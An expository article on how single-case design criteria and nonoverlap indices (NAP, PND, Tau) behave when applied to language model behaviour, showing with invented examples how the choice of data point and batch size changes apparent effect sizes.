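# What counts as a data point when single-case criteria are applied to language model behaviour

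## Single-case criteria and the possible data points

A single-case experiment tests an intervention on one subject by measuring the same behaviour repeatedly, first without the intervention and then with it. Psychologists and special educators have used the method for decades, mostly when there are too few people for a group trial. The subject need not be a person. A large language model, a program that responds to text by drawing one word fragment at a time from probabilities fixed in training, also shows behaviour that an experimenter can count, intervene on and count again. The usual single-case criteria then apply to the graph of those counts, but someone has to decide what each point on the graph represents. That decision is nearly automatic when the subject is a child, but a language model allows at least four reasonable choices, and the same change in behaviour can look faint under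 one and overwhelming under another.

### The subject as its own control

*Single-Case Designs Technical Documentation* (Kratochwill, Hitchcock and colleagues, 2010) sets out the logic of single-case designs in pilot standards for the What Works Clearinghouse, the US Department of Education's service for reviewing research on teaching. The *case* is the one unit that receives the intervention, usually a person but sometimes a whole classroom. A *phase* is a run of measurements under one condition. Phase A, the baseline, is measured without the intervention, and phase B is measured with it. The analyst extends the pattern in A to forecast what would have happened without the intervention, then checks whether the measurements in B differ from that forecast. Because the case is compared with itself, differences between people, which complicate group studies, do not affect the comparison.

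A single change from A to B cannot demonstrate that the intervention changed the behaviour, as Manolov, Losada and colleagues (2016) point out in *Analyzing Two-Phase Single-Case Data with Non-overlap and Mean Difference Indices*. The pupil may have changed medication in the same week, or simply grown older. The standard remedy is withdrawal. In an ABAB design, the experimenter introduces the intervention, takes it away and introduces it again. This gives the behaviour three chances to change, and an outside event would have to coincide with all three to explain the result. Kratochwill and colleagues require three such demonstrations, but concede that the number has no formal basis beyond professional convention. Withdrawal does not work when people cannot unlearn what the intervention taught them, such as long division. Experimenters then use a multiple baseline design, which runs several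 AB series side by side and starts B at a different time in each.

### What analysts inspect, and the numbers they attach to it

Visual analysts look at six features of the graph. *Level* is the mean of a phase, *trend* is the slope of its best-fitting straight line, and *variability* is the range or standard deviation of the points around that line. *Immediacy* compares the last three points of one phase with the first three of the next. *Overlap* is the proportion of points in one phase that fall within the range of the previous phase. *Consistency* is the similarity between phases under the same condition. The two A phases should look alike, and so should the two B phases.

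Kratochwill and colleagues give a worked example in which the behaviour is a child's tantrums. The first baseline has eleven sessions with values between 50% and 75%, a mean of 66% and a slight upward trend. No point in the first intervention phase overlaps with the baseline values. One point overlaps when the intervention stops, and none overlap when it returns. Each change is immediate, and phases of the same kind resemble each other, so the analyst counts three demonstrations and infers a causal relation.

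Real graphs are seldom so clear. Manolov (2026), in *A tutorial for software options to aid in assessing functional relations*, gives insufficient agreement between raters as a reason to structure the procedure and support it with software. He also notes that the Clearinghouse's latest standards leave out visual analysis, over objections from Kratochwill and others. Numerical indices of nonoverlap, the degree to which the values of one phase lie beyond those of the other, are one way to make the judgement less subjective. *Effect size in single-case research* (2011) compares nine such indices, but three are enough here, and a small invented data set shows how they work. In it, an observer records the percentage of each lesson that a pupil spends on task, for five lessons without a reward scheme and five with one.

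| Phase | Values in order of time (%) | Level (%) |
|---|---|---|
| A, no scheme | 20, 10, 40, 20, 30 | 24 |
| B, reward scheme | 50, 30, 60, 50, 70 | 52 |

The level rises by 28 points. Immediacy is weaker, with a jump of 17 points from the last three A values, which average 30, to the first three B values, which average about 47. The two figures differ because the values trend upward, by 3 points a lesson in A and by 6 in B.

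The *percentage of nonoverlapping data* (PND) is the share of B points above the highest A point. The highest A point is 40 and four of the five B points exceed it, so PND is 80%. When the aim is to reduce a behaviour, the analyst instead counts the B points below the lowest A point, as *Weighted Blankets and Sleep Quality in Children with Autism Spectrum Disorders* explains. Scruggs, Mastropieri and Casto proposed the index in 1987, according to Pustejovsky (2015).

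The *nonoverlap of all pairs* (NAP) uses every value. The analyst compares each A point with each B point and computes

NAP = (pairs in which B is higher + half the tied pairs) ÷ (all pairs).

Nonoverlap of all pairs (NAP) is the probability that a randomly chosen B point exceeds a randomly chosen A point, with ties counting half. Two identical phases therefore give 50%. Here, five A points and five B points make 25 pairs. The four B values of 50 or more exceed every A value, which adds 20 to the count. The remaining B value, 30, exceeds three A values, equals one and is below one, which adds 3.5. NAP is therefore 23.5 ÷ 25, or 94%.

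*Tau* uses the same pairs but subtracts the losses from the wins, which gives (23 − 1) ÷ 25 = 0.88. Ties add nothing to the numerator but still count in the denominator. *The Effectiveness of a Technology-Supported Behavioral Intervention Package for Teaching Earthquake Safety* states this rule for Tau-U, a version of Tau that can also correct for a trend in the baseline. Without that correction, Tau is always 2 × NAP − 1, so it carries the same information as NAP on a scale where zero means no difference.

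PND is fragile because it depends on one baseline point, an objection that *Quantitative Synthesis of Personalized Trials Studies* also makes. If the pupil had one good day in the baseline and the 40 were a 70, PND would fall from 80% to zero, while NAP would fall from 94% to 80%. All three indices also stop increasing once the phases are completely separated, a weakness that Manolov and colleagues note for NAP. If every A value is 40, a B phase at 41 and a B phase at 100 both score the maximum, because the indices measure how little the phases overlap and not the size of the gap between them.

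Parker and Vannest introduced NAP in *An Improved Effect Size for Single-Case Research* (2009) and tried it on 200 published AB contrasts. They also set the bands for interpreting it, which *Effects of Horseback Riding on the Postural Control of Autistic Children* reports as weak up to 65%, medium from 66% to 92% and large from 93%. The pupil's 94% is therefore a large effect. A NAP of 50% means no difference, so the threshold for a medium effect is not high, but *Effectiveness of a Transdiagnostic Emotion‐Focused Treatment in Clinical Care* uses 65% as its criterion for a patient's response to treatment.

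The cutoffs for the bands also vary. *Effects of the AMPPS One-on-One Mathematics Intervention on Students’ Complex Computation* starts "large" at 94%. *Effectiveness of training in expressing positive emotions, reacting to change* starts "medium" at 0.32 and "large" at 0.85. These are almost exactly the usual cutoffs of 0.66 and 0.93 converted to the Tau scale (2 × 0.66 − 1 = 0.32, and 2 × 0.93 − 1 = 0.86), though the paper calls the index NAP. *Using Behavioural Skills Training with Healthcare Staff to Promote Greater Independence* explicitly reports a NAP rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A published value of 0.60 is weak on the usual NAP scale but medium on the Tau scale, so the reader has to find out which scale was used.

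### How many points a phase needs

The 2010 pilot standards required at least five points in every phase of an ABAB or multiple baseline design for the top rating, and accepted three "with reservations". The What Works Clearinghouse (2022) raised the requirement for the first baseline to six in version 5.0 of its handbook and kept five for the later phases. Three per phase still earns the rating with reservations. However, a phase whose points are all identical needs only three for the top rating, on the reasoning that more points would add no information.

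Version 5.0 also uses NAP to check the baseline. Reviewers compare the last three points of the first baseline with all the earlier ones, and a NAP above 85% in the direction of improvement rules out the top rating, because the behaviour may have been improving already. The handbook describes this threshold as "relatively arbitrary and novel". The pupil's baseline would fail the check. Comparing its last three values (40, 20, 30) with its first two (20, 10) gives 5.5 out of 6, or 92%, although few people would see much of a trend in five lessons with such uneven results. The What Works Clearinghouse preferred NAP here because its magnitude, unlike that of many other nonoverlap indices, does not depend on the number of points in a phase. PND does, because a longer baseline is more likely to include an extreme value that lowers the index.

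In *Negative Effects of Minimum Requirements for Data Points in Multiple Baseline Designs*, a position statement for the research division of the Council for Exceptional Children, Harris, Stevenson and Kauffman (2019) criticised the five-point rule as it stood in version 4.0. Single-case researchers had long worked with a minimum of three points and added more only if the series had not settled. A pupil who cannot add fractions will keep failing a fractions test, and school records often show this before the study begins. Making the pupil fail five times may do harm, and leaving a self-injuring child untreated for the sake of a longer baseline is worse. Harris and colleagues also objected on statistical grounds that pupils tire of a test they cannot do, so their scores fall during a long baseline and the intervention then looks better than it is. They wanted three or four points to count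 in full where the series was stable and one of several further conditions held, such as prior evidence of a steady problem or a risk of harm. Version 5.0 only partly meets this request, since its exception covers baselines with no variability but not those that are merely low and steady.

Most of this objection does not apply to a language model. An experimenter can send each request as a *stateless call*, in a fresh context with no memory of earlier requests, so fatigue does not build up and a longer baseline requires only more computing time. The argument from stability still applies. The number of points needed depends on how much they vary, and for a model that variation depends on what the experimenter chose to count as a point.

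### What a point is when the subject is a person

In the tantrum example, each point is a session. An observer divides the session into ten-second intervals, records whether the child had a tantrum in each, and plots the share of intervals with a tantrum, so one point summarises dozens or hundreds of yes-or-no observations. Other studies plot a weekly questionnaire score, a day's physical activity or the result of one test. The Clearinghouse requires authors to show the raw data for individual observation sessions, not just a mean for each phase. It also lists a change in session length among the changes that can confound a comparison between conditions. This makes sense because a longer session averages over more behaviour, so its values scatter less.

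Such points take time and work to collect. For observed behaviour, a second assessor has to score at least 20% of them independently, and the next session may be a day or a week away. *Exploring the utility of robots as distractors during a delay-of-gratification task* had three sessions in each condition for each child, so NAP was calculated from nine pairs and a single pair could change it by 11 percentage points. The points also come in a fixed order. The child carries experience from one session into the next, and neighbouring values tend to be similar.

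With sensors, a data point no longer has to correspond to a session. *A Primer on Digital Health N-of-1 Studies and Single-Case Designs* (Daza, 2026) describes a sleep deprivation experiment in which a monitor read the participant's blood glucose about every 14 minutes, or some 103 times a day. A researcher can plot such data by reading, day or treatment period. N-of-1 trials, the medical relative of single-case designs, typically use one measurement per treatment period in the analysis, whereas single-case designs use several per phase. Kratochwill and colleagues suggest several responses to an unstable baseline, including considering whether the researcher has chosen the wrong unit to measure.

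### Four candidates for a language model

A language model receives a *prompt*, the text it responds to, and returns a *completion*. Because the model samples, the same prompt can produce different completions, and a setting called *temperature* controls how random the sampling is. The case here is a model whose weights (the numbers that training adjusts), system prompt (standing instructions that precede every exchange) and sampling settings stay fixed.

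The smallest possible data point is one completion, plotted as 1 if it shows the behaviour and 0 if it does not. The experimenter can also send one prompt many times and plot the share of completions that show the behaviour, the *per-prompt rate*. If the experimenter pools completions to several prompts, the share is a *batch rate*, and the number of completions pooled is the *batch size*, k. Developers also save copies of a model's weights during training, called *checkpoints*, and a graph can plot one value for each checkpoint.

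The possible data points nest inside one another. The completions to one prompt give a per-prompt rate, and a batch's rate is the plain average of its per-prompt rates if every prompt has the same number of completions. The value plotted for a checkpoint is normally also a batch rate, measured on one copy of the weights. However, a series of checkpoints fits the idea of a single case less well, because the weights differ from one point to the next. It is more like observing a child at successive ages than in successive lessons.

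A batch is built most like a human session, since both pool many small observations into a proportion. A single completion corresponds to one ten-second interval of the tantrum record, which Kratochwill and colleagues never plot by itself. The Clearinghouse wrote its rules for pupils, classrooms and schools, where the school day largely determines when a session ends, but an experimenter can end a batch anywhere. A minimum number of points is also easy to meet with a model. An ABAB design with six points in the first phase and five in each of the others needs 21 points, and either 21 single completions, which a model can produce in minutes, or 1,050 completions in batches of 50 would meet that requirement.

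The exception for phases without variability works even less well when each completion is a data point. If a model shows some behaviour in 20% of its completions, independently each time, the probability that three completions in a row all lack it is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. The experimenter would then have a flat baseline of three points at zero, and the handbook's reasoning that more points would add nothing would be wrong. That reasoning is sound enough for session summaries, because three identical sessions rest on many observations. Even 21 completions to a single prompt are repeated measurements of one unit, and treating them as independent evidence about the model's behaviour in general is what statisticians call pseudoreplication.

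### An invented example

The following experiment and its numbers are invented. The behaviour measured is asking a clarifying question before attempting a task. Five of the ten prompts are complete requests, such as converting 40 miles to kilometres. The other five omit something the model would need, such as the occasion for a speech. In phase B, the experimenter adds one sentence to the end of every prompt, inviting questions if anything is unclear. The weights, system prompt and sampling settings stay the same, and every request is a stateless call, so deleting the sentence restores the baseline condition exactly.

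| Prompts in the invented example | Rate in A | Rate in B |
|---|---|---|
| Five complete requests | 0% | 0% |
| Five incomplete requests | 40% | 100% |
| All ten | 20% | 50% |

The overall rates are averages over the ten prompts: (5 × 0% + 5 × 40%) ÷ 10 = 20% in A, and (5 × 0% + 5 × 100%) ÷ 10 = 50% in B. No single prompt has a rate of 20% in A or 50% in B.

If the experimenter draws ten completions to each prompt in each phase, or one hundred per phase, the same completions can be plotted as four quite different graphs.

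| Data point | Points per phase | Values in A | Values in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One completion | 100 | about 80 zeros and 20 ones | 50 zeros and 50 ones |
| Per-prompt rate | 10 | five at 0%, five scattered around 40% | five at 0%, five at 100% |
| Batch rate, each prompt once (k = 10) | 10 | scattered around 20%, never above 50% | all exactly 50% |
| Checkpoint | 1 | about 20% | 50% |

The checkpoint row has only one point because the weights are fixed, and a second point would need a second copy of the model. The level rises from about 20% to 50% in every row, but the variability in B differs. It is as large as it can be for a yes-or-no measure when the points are completions, and it is zero when each point is a batch that contains every prompt once.

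## One completion as the data point

Suppose the experimenter in the invented example plots every completion separately. For each point, the experimenter picks one of the ten prompts at random and the model responds once. A point is 1 if the model asks a clarifying question, which has a 20% chance of happening in phase A (pA) and a 50% chance in phase B (pB).

### A graph with two heights

The points form two horizontal rows, at 0% and 100%, and a line joining them zigzags between the two. About one point in five is in the top row in phase A, and about half are in phase B. No point lies at the level of its phase, such as 20% in A, because a single completion either counts as a question or doesn't.

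A visual analyst normally reads the level first and then judges how closely the points cluster around it. When the points are zeros and ones, the level already determines the spread. Squaring a 0 or a 1 leaves it unchanged, so if the rate is p, the mean of the squared values is also p. The variance is the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean, which is p − p², or p(1 − p). This gives a standard deviation of 0.40 in A and 0.50 in B. The behaviour looks less stable in B only because its rate has moved to 50%, where p(1 − p) is largest. Had the rate risen from 50% to 80%, the standard deviation would have fallen from 0.50 to 0.40, and the intervention would seem to have made the behaviour more stable. According to *Introduction to Case-Specific Effect Sizes*, variation in human studies also tends to depend on the mean when the outcome is a frequency or a percentage, but for single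 completions the mean determines the variation exactly.

The graph also doesn't show where the scatter comes from. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) splits the variance of a yes-or-no outcome into two parts, one due to differences in rate between prompts and the other due to chance within each prompt. In phase A of the invented example, the first part is 0.04 and the second is 0.12. In phase B they are 0.25 and zero, because the model always asks about the incomplete requests and never about the complete ones. The graph of phase B therefore looks random even though the model's behaviour is perfectly consistent.

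Immediacy is also hard to judge. The mean of three completions can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. If the behaviour occurs in 20% of completions in phase A and 50% in phase B, the first three points of B have a higher mean than the last three of A about 65% of the time. The two means are equal about 25% of the time, and about 10% of the time the behaviour seems to drop when the intervention begins.

### NAP and Tau for zeros and ones

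NAP counts a win for B in full and a tie as half. For single completions, the probability of each follows from the two rates:

- B is higher only if the B point is 1 and the A point is 0, which has probability pB(1 − pA).
- The points tie if both are 1, with probability pA·pB, or both are 0, with probability (1 − pA)(1 − pB).

Adding the first probability to half the second gives

NAP = pB(1 − pA) + ½[pA·pB + (1 − pA)(1 − pB)]

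= pB − pA·pB + ½ − ½pA − ½pB + pA·pB

= 0.5 + (pB − pA)/2.

Tau is 2 × NAP − 1, so it equals pB − pA, the difference in rates. In the invented example, B wins 40% of the pairs, loses 10% and ties the other 50%. Each tie counts as half a win, so NAP is 0.40 + 0.25 = 0.65 and Tau is 0.30.

The same formulas hold for the proportions of ones in any actual graph, so NAP adds no information beyond the two phase levels. The advantage is that Tau for single completions is an ordinary measure of effect size, which it no longer is when each point averages many completions.

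However, the usual bands for NAP suit such points badly. A "medium" effect starts at 66%, which requires the rate to change by 32 percentage points, and a "large" one starts at 93%, which requires a change of 86 points. Parker and Vannest derived these bands from a visual assessment of published graphs, in which each point typically represents a whole session. Pustejovsky and Chen (2022), in *Synthesis of non-overlap of all pairs using logistic transformation*, reanalysed 366 effects from studies of communication aids for people with autism. They found that the NAP values clustered near 100%, with an average of 90% or 95% depending on the statistical model. A reader used to such values will consider 65% a small effect.

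The baseline also limits how high NAP can go. If the intervention made the behaviour certain, pB would be 1 and NAP would be 1 − pA/2. With a baseline of 20%, that is 90%, which is only "medium", and any baseline above 14% puts "large" out of reach. *Assessing Nonoverlap in Single-Case Data* (Manolov and Tanious, 2024) lists the ceiling at 100% among the main difficulties with NAP, but with single completions, strong effects may never reach that ceiling. The ceiling in the invented example is lower still. Half of the ten prompts, such as "convert 40 miles to kilometres", need no clarifying question, so the ideal rate is 50%. The added sentence produces exactly that rate, yet the usual label for the resulting NAP is "weak".

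Short phases make the results less reliable. With five points in each, about 24% of experiments would show no change or a fall, even though the true rate has more than doubled. Each point appears in five of the 25 pairs, so by the measure that Pustejovsky and Chen use, the pairs are equivalent to only about 11 independent trials. With 100 completions per phase, the standard error of NAP falls from 14 percentage points to about 3, provided the completions are independent.

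### PND and the single baseline occurrence

If even one of the m baseline completions is a 1, no B point can exceed it and PND is zero. If all of them are 0, which has probability (1 − pA)^m, PND is the share of ones in B. Its expected value is therefore

expected PND = (1 − pA)^m × pB.

The average PND is 0.8⁵ × 0.5, or about 16%, with five baseline points and about 5% with ten. Neither average describes a typical experiment. With five baseline points, PND is zero in 67% of experiments and about 50% in the rest. *Procedural sensitivities of the non-overlap effect sizes for single-case designs* (Pustejovsky, 2015) reports the customary guidelines, under which a PND below 50% is "ineffective" and one of 90% or more is "very effective".

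He also confirmed by simulation that when an intervention has no effect on a continuously recorded behaviour, the expected PND is 100% ÷ (m + 1), or 17% for five baseline points. The expected PND is about the same for an intervention that raises the rate at which a model asks questions from 20% to 50%, when each point is one completion.

PND also depends on the direction of change. If the aim were to reduce the behaviour from 50% to 20%, a B point could fall below every baseline point only if all the baseline completions were 1s. With five baseline points, expected PND would then be 0.5⁵ × 0.8, or 2.5%, instead of 16%. NAP, counted in the direction of improvement, is 65% for both directions of change.

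### When an effect can look obvious

The formulas give these values for several invented pairs of rates:

| Rate in A → rate in B | NAP | Tau | Expected PND, 5 baseline points | Expected PND, 10 baseline points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% → 30% | 65% | 0.30 | 30% | 30% |
| 20% → 50% | 65% | 0.30 | 16% | 5% |
| 50% → 80% | 65% | 0.30 | 2.5% | 0.1% |
| 20% → 100% | 90% | 0.80 | 33% | 11% |
| 2% → 95% | 97% | 0.93 | 86% | 78% |

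Only the last row would persuade most analysts, and it requires a behaviour that almost never occurs in one phase and almost always occurs in the other. Perfect separation, with the behaviour absent from every A point and present in every B point, is even rarer. With five points in each phase, it would happen in about 1% of experiments at the rates in the invented example.

This strictness is useful when a behaviour should never occur. Suppose an experimenter claims that a model reveals a password only when the prompt contains a particular sentence. One leak in the baseline refutes the claim, so a PND of zero is the right result. For an intervention meant to stop leaks altogether, the natural index is the percentage of zero data, which *Introduction to Case-Specific Effect Sizes* lists as a measure of how far a treatment reaches its goal. For single completions, it is 1 − pB, whatever the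 baseline was. Each leak is plotted at full height, whereas a batch with one leak in 50 completions would be plotted at 2%, close to the floor. A short phase B without leaks is still weak evidence, because a model that leaks in 2% of completions has a 36% chance of producing 50 in a row without a leak.

The same strictness hides real change when a behaviour is meant to become more or less frequent, as with asking clarifying questions and most matters of style and helpfulness. An increase from 20% to 50% of completions matters to users, but an experimenter who looks for it in a row of single completions will usually miss it.

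### Graded scores

Half the pairs in the invented example tie because the scoring allows only two values. An experimenter could instead have another language model, a *judge*, rate each completion from 1 to 10 for how far it seeks clarification. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes an evaluation tool from the AI company Anthropic that uses both kinds of score. A judge rates from 1 to 10 how strongly each test conversation shows a behaviour, and the tool reports the share rated 7 or higher and can also report the average rating.

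Some invented ratings show how much this choice matters. Suppose the judge gives every clarifying question an 8. It gives all other completions a 2 in phase A and a 4 in phase B, where the model ends them with an offer to revise. With a cutoff of 7, the rates are still 20% and 50%, and NAP is 65%. If NAP is calculated from the ratings instead, the 40% of pairs in which neither completion asks a clarifying question change from ties to wins for B, and NAP rises to 85%. If the other completions had received a 3 in A and a 2 in B, those pairs would have become losses and NAP would have been 45%, which suggests a slight harm. A rating scale that agrees with the yes-or-no scores can change only the tied pairs, so it can put NAP anywhere from 40% to 90%. The experimenter should therefore fix the scale before seeing any results.

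Human studies have a similar problem. In Pustejovsky's simulations of a behaviour that fell by half, the expected NAP was 81% if the observer checked for the behaviour at the end of each 30-second interval, and 96% if the observer noted whether it occurred at any time during each 10-second interval.

In *Binarization Flattens the Score Space*, Cole (2026) argues for keeping the grades. He studied judges whose pass or fail verdicts serve as rewards in training, and showed that scores can move towards or away from the cutoff without changing any verdict. He constructed 14 such changes from a judge's scores on mathematics and science problems. Pass-or-fail scoring missed all of them, and adding a middle grade made each one detectable. Cole recommends at least three grades, but shows that even a continuous score cannot distinguish real improvement from a flattering style that raises every criterion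 in the same proportions. However, Gupta and colleagues found that their judge agreed with human raters most consistently at the two ends of the scale, so the distinctions that a cutoff discards in the middle may be partly noise. In the invented example, a polite offer to revise an answer is not a clarifying question, so the yes-or-no score better measures what the experimenter set out to change.

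A finer scale does not guarantee fewer ties either. The judge that Landesberg tested could give any score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 values. It gave the same score to both responses in about 67% of pairs of responses to the same prompt, a higher share of ties than yes-or-no scoring produces in the invented example. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, examined *token probabilities*, the chances that the judge assigns to each possible next piece of text. When they took the single most likely rating on a 9-point scale, one judge, GPT-4o, tied on 17% of pairs, and a 99-point scale did not help. They then averaged all the possible ratings, weighted by probability. In 72% of the pairs that had tied, this average favoured the response that people preferred, so the ties had hidden real differences.

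But probabilities break ties even when there is no real difference. *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025) reports two runs of an identical query that both printed a score of 3 but had weighted averages of 3.10 and 3.18. NAP would count that pair as a full win for one side. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, found that token probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 vary noticeably between identical runs, while those near 0 or 1 hardly change. Printed ratings can vary too. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), at least one in five repeated ratings of the same response differed from the most frequent rating.

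An experimenter can also skip the judge and plot the probability that the model under study assigns to a particular answer. This works for a "yes" or "no" but not for a clarifying question, which the model can word in many ways. The most probable answer may also differ from the one the model prints. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) gives the example of an option that the model can write in two forms, each with probability 0.25. The option's total probability of 0.50 exceeds a rival's 0.40, but a model that always picks the most likely next token would print the rival.

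## A batch rate as the data point

Pooling completions makes the graph easier to read. The experimenter in the invented example can collect k completions, count how many ask a clarifying question and plot the share as one point. With k = 10, a point can take eleven values instead of two, and with k = 50 the graph looks much like one from a classroom. The model still asks a clarifying question in 20% of completions in phase A and 50% in phase B, but NAP and PND both rise with k, which the experimenter chooses.

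### How averaging shrinks the scatter

Each completion has variance p(1 − p), and the variances of independent completions add, so the number of questions in a batch of k completions has variance k × p(1 − p). Dividing that number by k to get a rate divides the variance by k², leaving p(1 − p)/k. The standard deviation of a batch rate is the square root of this, so it is inversely proportional to the square root of k, and four times as many completions halve it.

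Ties aside, NAP is the chance that a B point minus an A point is above zero. That difference averages pB − pA, and its variance is the sum of the two batch variances. Unless the batches are very small, it roughly follows a normal distribution, which gives

NAP ≈ Φ[(pB − pA) × √k ÷ √(pA(1 − pA) + pB(1 − pB))],

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. The formula assumes a freshly drawn prompt for each completion, because batches that reuse the same prompts scatter differently. For 20% against 50%, the difference is 0.30 and the second square root is √(0.16 + 0.25), or 0.64, so NAP is about Φ(0.47 × √k).

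| Batch size (k) | Standard deviation in A | Standard deviation in B | NAP by the formula | Exact NAP | Expected PND, 5 baseline points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 points | 50 points | 68% | 65% | 16% |
| 5 | 18 points | 22 points | 85% | 84% | 48% |
| 10 | 13 points | 16 points | 93% | 92% | 70% |
| 20 | 9 points | 11 points | 98% | 98% | 90% |
| 50 | 6 points | 7 points | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99% |

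The formula slightly overestimates for small batches, where the rates can take only a few values and ties are common. At k = 10 the error changes the classification, because the exact 92% is "medium" on Parker and Vannest's bands and the approximate 93% is "large". With 11 completions per batch, both are "large". Under the customary guidelines for PND, the intervention is "ineffective" at k = 5, "effective" at k = 10 and "very effective" at k = 20.

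### One set of completions, several verdicts

An experimenter can also choose k after the results are in. Suppose the model has produced 100 completions in each phase, with 20 clarifying questions in A and 50 in B. The level rises from 20% to 50% however the completions are batched, but NAP changes with the batch size. Plotted one by one, the completions give a NAP of 65%, which is "weak". Grouped at random into ten batches of ten per phase, they usually give a NAP near 92%. Five batches of twenty raise it to about 98%, and five points per phase were enough for the top rating under the 2010 pilot standards.

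The grouped graph looks more convincing and has the highest NAP, but a test that uses only the order of its points is weaker than a test of the raw counts. If the intervention did nothing, all five B points would exceed all five A points by luck about once in 252 experiments. A split as lopsided as 20 questions in 100 completions against 50 in another 100 would arise by luck less than once in 100,000.

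People who judge graphs by eye respond to grouping in much the same way. In *The effect of the level of data presentation on visual analysts’ decisions* (2024), eleven participants rated the size of the intervention effect in graphs of identical data sets that differed only in how many measurements each point combined, as when a researcher turns daily scores into a weekly composite. They rated the effect as larger when each point combined more measurements. The sample was small, but the difference was statistically significant, and it is expected because grouping reduces the scatter.

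### Making a two-point difference look large

Consider another invented intervention, which raises a behaviour from 10% to 12% of completions. Few users would notice, since only one request in fifty turns out differently. For single completions NAP is 51%. Batches of 100 bring it to about 67%, already a "medium" effect. Solving the formula for k gives

k = z² × [pA(1 − pA) + pB(1 − pB)] ÷ (pB − pA)²,

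where z is the value at which Φ reaches the desired NAP. For a NAP of 93%, z is 1.476, and k comes to about 1,070. With five points per phase, that is some 10,700 completions for a difference of two percentage points that the bands would call "large". A change from 20% to 21% needs about 7,100 completions per point. As long as the two rates differ at all, some batch size will make the phases separate almost completely.

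If the intervention does nothing and both phases use the same batch size k, NAP averages 50% at every k, but individual experiments vary around that average. With five points per phase and no ties, NAP reaches the "medium" band (66% or more) in about 21% of such experiments. Larger batches do not reduce that figure, because it depends on the number of points. With twenty points per phase, it falls to about 4%.

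A large k therefore doesn't create an effect where none exists. But an effect of exactly zero is unusual for a language model, because adding any sentence to a prompt changes the probabilities of the words that follow, if only slightly. The experimenter can thus expect some difference in rate before running the experiment, and NAP will detect it with enough completions per point.

Both phases need the same batch size, k. Suppose the true rate is 20% in both phases, but the experimenter uses batches of 100 in A and batches of ten in B. The B points scatter three times as widely, and PND counts those above the highest A point. With five baseline points, the expected PND is about 32%, roughly double what a continuous measure would give for an intervention with no effect. NAP barely changes, averaging 48%.

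### The same problem with human observers

In observations of human behaviour, the length of the session corresponds to k. Pustejovsky examined session length in the simulations behind his warning about nonoverlap indices. He needed artificial data resembling a real observer's record, so he used a two-step model called an *alternating renewal process*.

The first step generates a stream of behaviour in which episodes alternate with gaps until the session ends. The lengths of both are drawn from exponential distributions, so short durations are common and long ones rare. The second step applies the rules of a recording system to the stream. Under *continuous recording*, the observer times every episode and plots the percentage of the session that the behaviour took up. Under the other two systems, the observer checks intervals of 10, 20 or 30 seconds.

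Pustejovsky simulated 10,000 AB designs for every combination of conditions and averaged each index over them. At baseline, the behaviour took up 20%, 50% or 80% of the time and occurred once or twice a minute. The intervention reduced both figures by 0%, 50% or 80%. Sessions lasted 5, 10, 15 or 20 minutes. Each phase had 5, 10, 15 or 20 sessions, and the simulations covered all sixteen pairings of phase lengths.

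In one set of conditions, the behaviour takes up 20% of the time and occurs twice a minute, so an episode lasts 6 seconds on average and a gap 24 seconds. A 5-minute baseline session contains about ten episodes and a 20-minute session about forty. The intervention halves the behaviour by stretching the average gap to 54 seconds. With continuous recording, the expected PND ranged from 42% to 94%, depending on the length of the session and the number of baseline sessions. By the customary guidelines, the same halving could be "ineffective" or "very effective". The range was narrower for behaviours that took up more of the time, mostly because their PND was already close to 100%.

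With no effect, expected PND under continuous recording was 1/(m + 1) regardless of session length. A given B point and the m baseline points then come from the same distribution, so each of the m + 1 points is equally likely to be the highest. Other recording systems deviated slightly from this value because they produced ties, and a B point that ties with the highest baseline point doesn't count towards PND. Batches of completions can deviate more. At k = 10, with five baseline points and a rate of 20% in both phases, expected PND is about 11% instead of 17%.

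A count of questions in a batch is more like the data in a second set of simulations, described in Pustejovsky's (2017) *Supplementary materials for “Procedural sensitivities of effect sizes for single-case designs”*. These cover behaviours with no real duration, such as hitting, which an observer simply counts. For a behaviour that occurred once every two minutes at baseline and half as often afterwards, Pustejovsky reports that the percentage of points beyond the baseline median, a measure related to PND, averaged 80% with 5-minute sessions and 96% with 20-minute ones. In the version of this simulation where the variance of a count equals its mean, the reasoning behind the k formula still applies and gives a NAP of about 74% for the short sessions and 90% for the long ones.

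More complicated designs don't remove the dependence. Some reviewers calculate an index for each pair of phases in an ABAB design and average the results, but as Pustejovsky points out, averaging values that share the same expectation doesn't change that expectation. He also expects versions that correct for a baseline trend to have the same problem, since they apply the same indices to the data after subtracting the trend.

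### From the draft to the published article

The range from 42% to 94% comes from a November 2015 draft that covered only nonoverlap indices. Pustejovsky (2016) explains in *New working paper* that a major revision added two other measures of effect size. The *standardized mean difference* divides the change in level by the standard deviation of the points, and the *log response ratio* is the natural logarithm of the level in B divided by the level in A. The article was published as *Procedural sensitivities of effect sizes for single-case designs with behavioral outcome measures* (Pustejovsky, 2019).

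The revision kept the central finding and the method but made the tone milder. According to the draft, researchers should not read nonoverlap indices as measures of effect size at all when the data come from behavioural observation. The published abstract describes a significant limitation to using them in meta-analysis, which combines many studies.

The standardized mean difference turned out to have the same fault as NAP, so switching to it doesn't solve the problem. Its denominator is the standard deviation of the points, which shrinks in proportion to 1/√k as the batch size k grows. In the invented example, dividing 30 percentage points by the standard deviation in A gives 0.75 for single completions and 5.3 for batches of fifty. The log response ratio was insensitive to the number and length of sessions, although recording whether the behaviour occurred at any time during an interval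 still distorted it.

### Strength of evidence and size of effect

NAP and PND can change while the effect stays the same. Pustejovsky suggests in the draft that they behave in some respects like test statistics, which combine the size of an effect with the precision of the measurement. It may therefore be more reasonable to read them as the strength of the evidence that an intervention did something. A high value would mean that the analyst can be confident of a change, though the change could still be tiny. The inventors of PND similarly described it in 1987 as a measure of how tangible or convincing an effect is.

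This reading is better than the usual one, but adding more points of the same quality increases a test statistic such as *t* while leaving expected NAP unchanged. NAP reflects the precision of each point, so regrouping 200 completions into fewer, larger batches can raise it without adding evidence. Expected PND even falls as the baseline gets longer, which a measure of evidence should not do.

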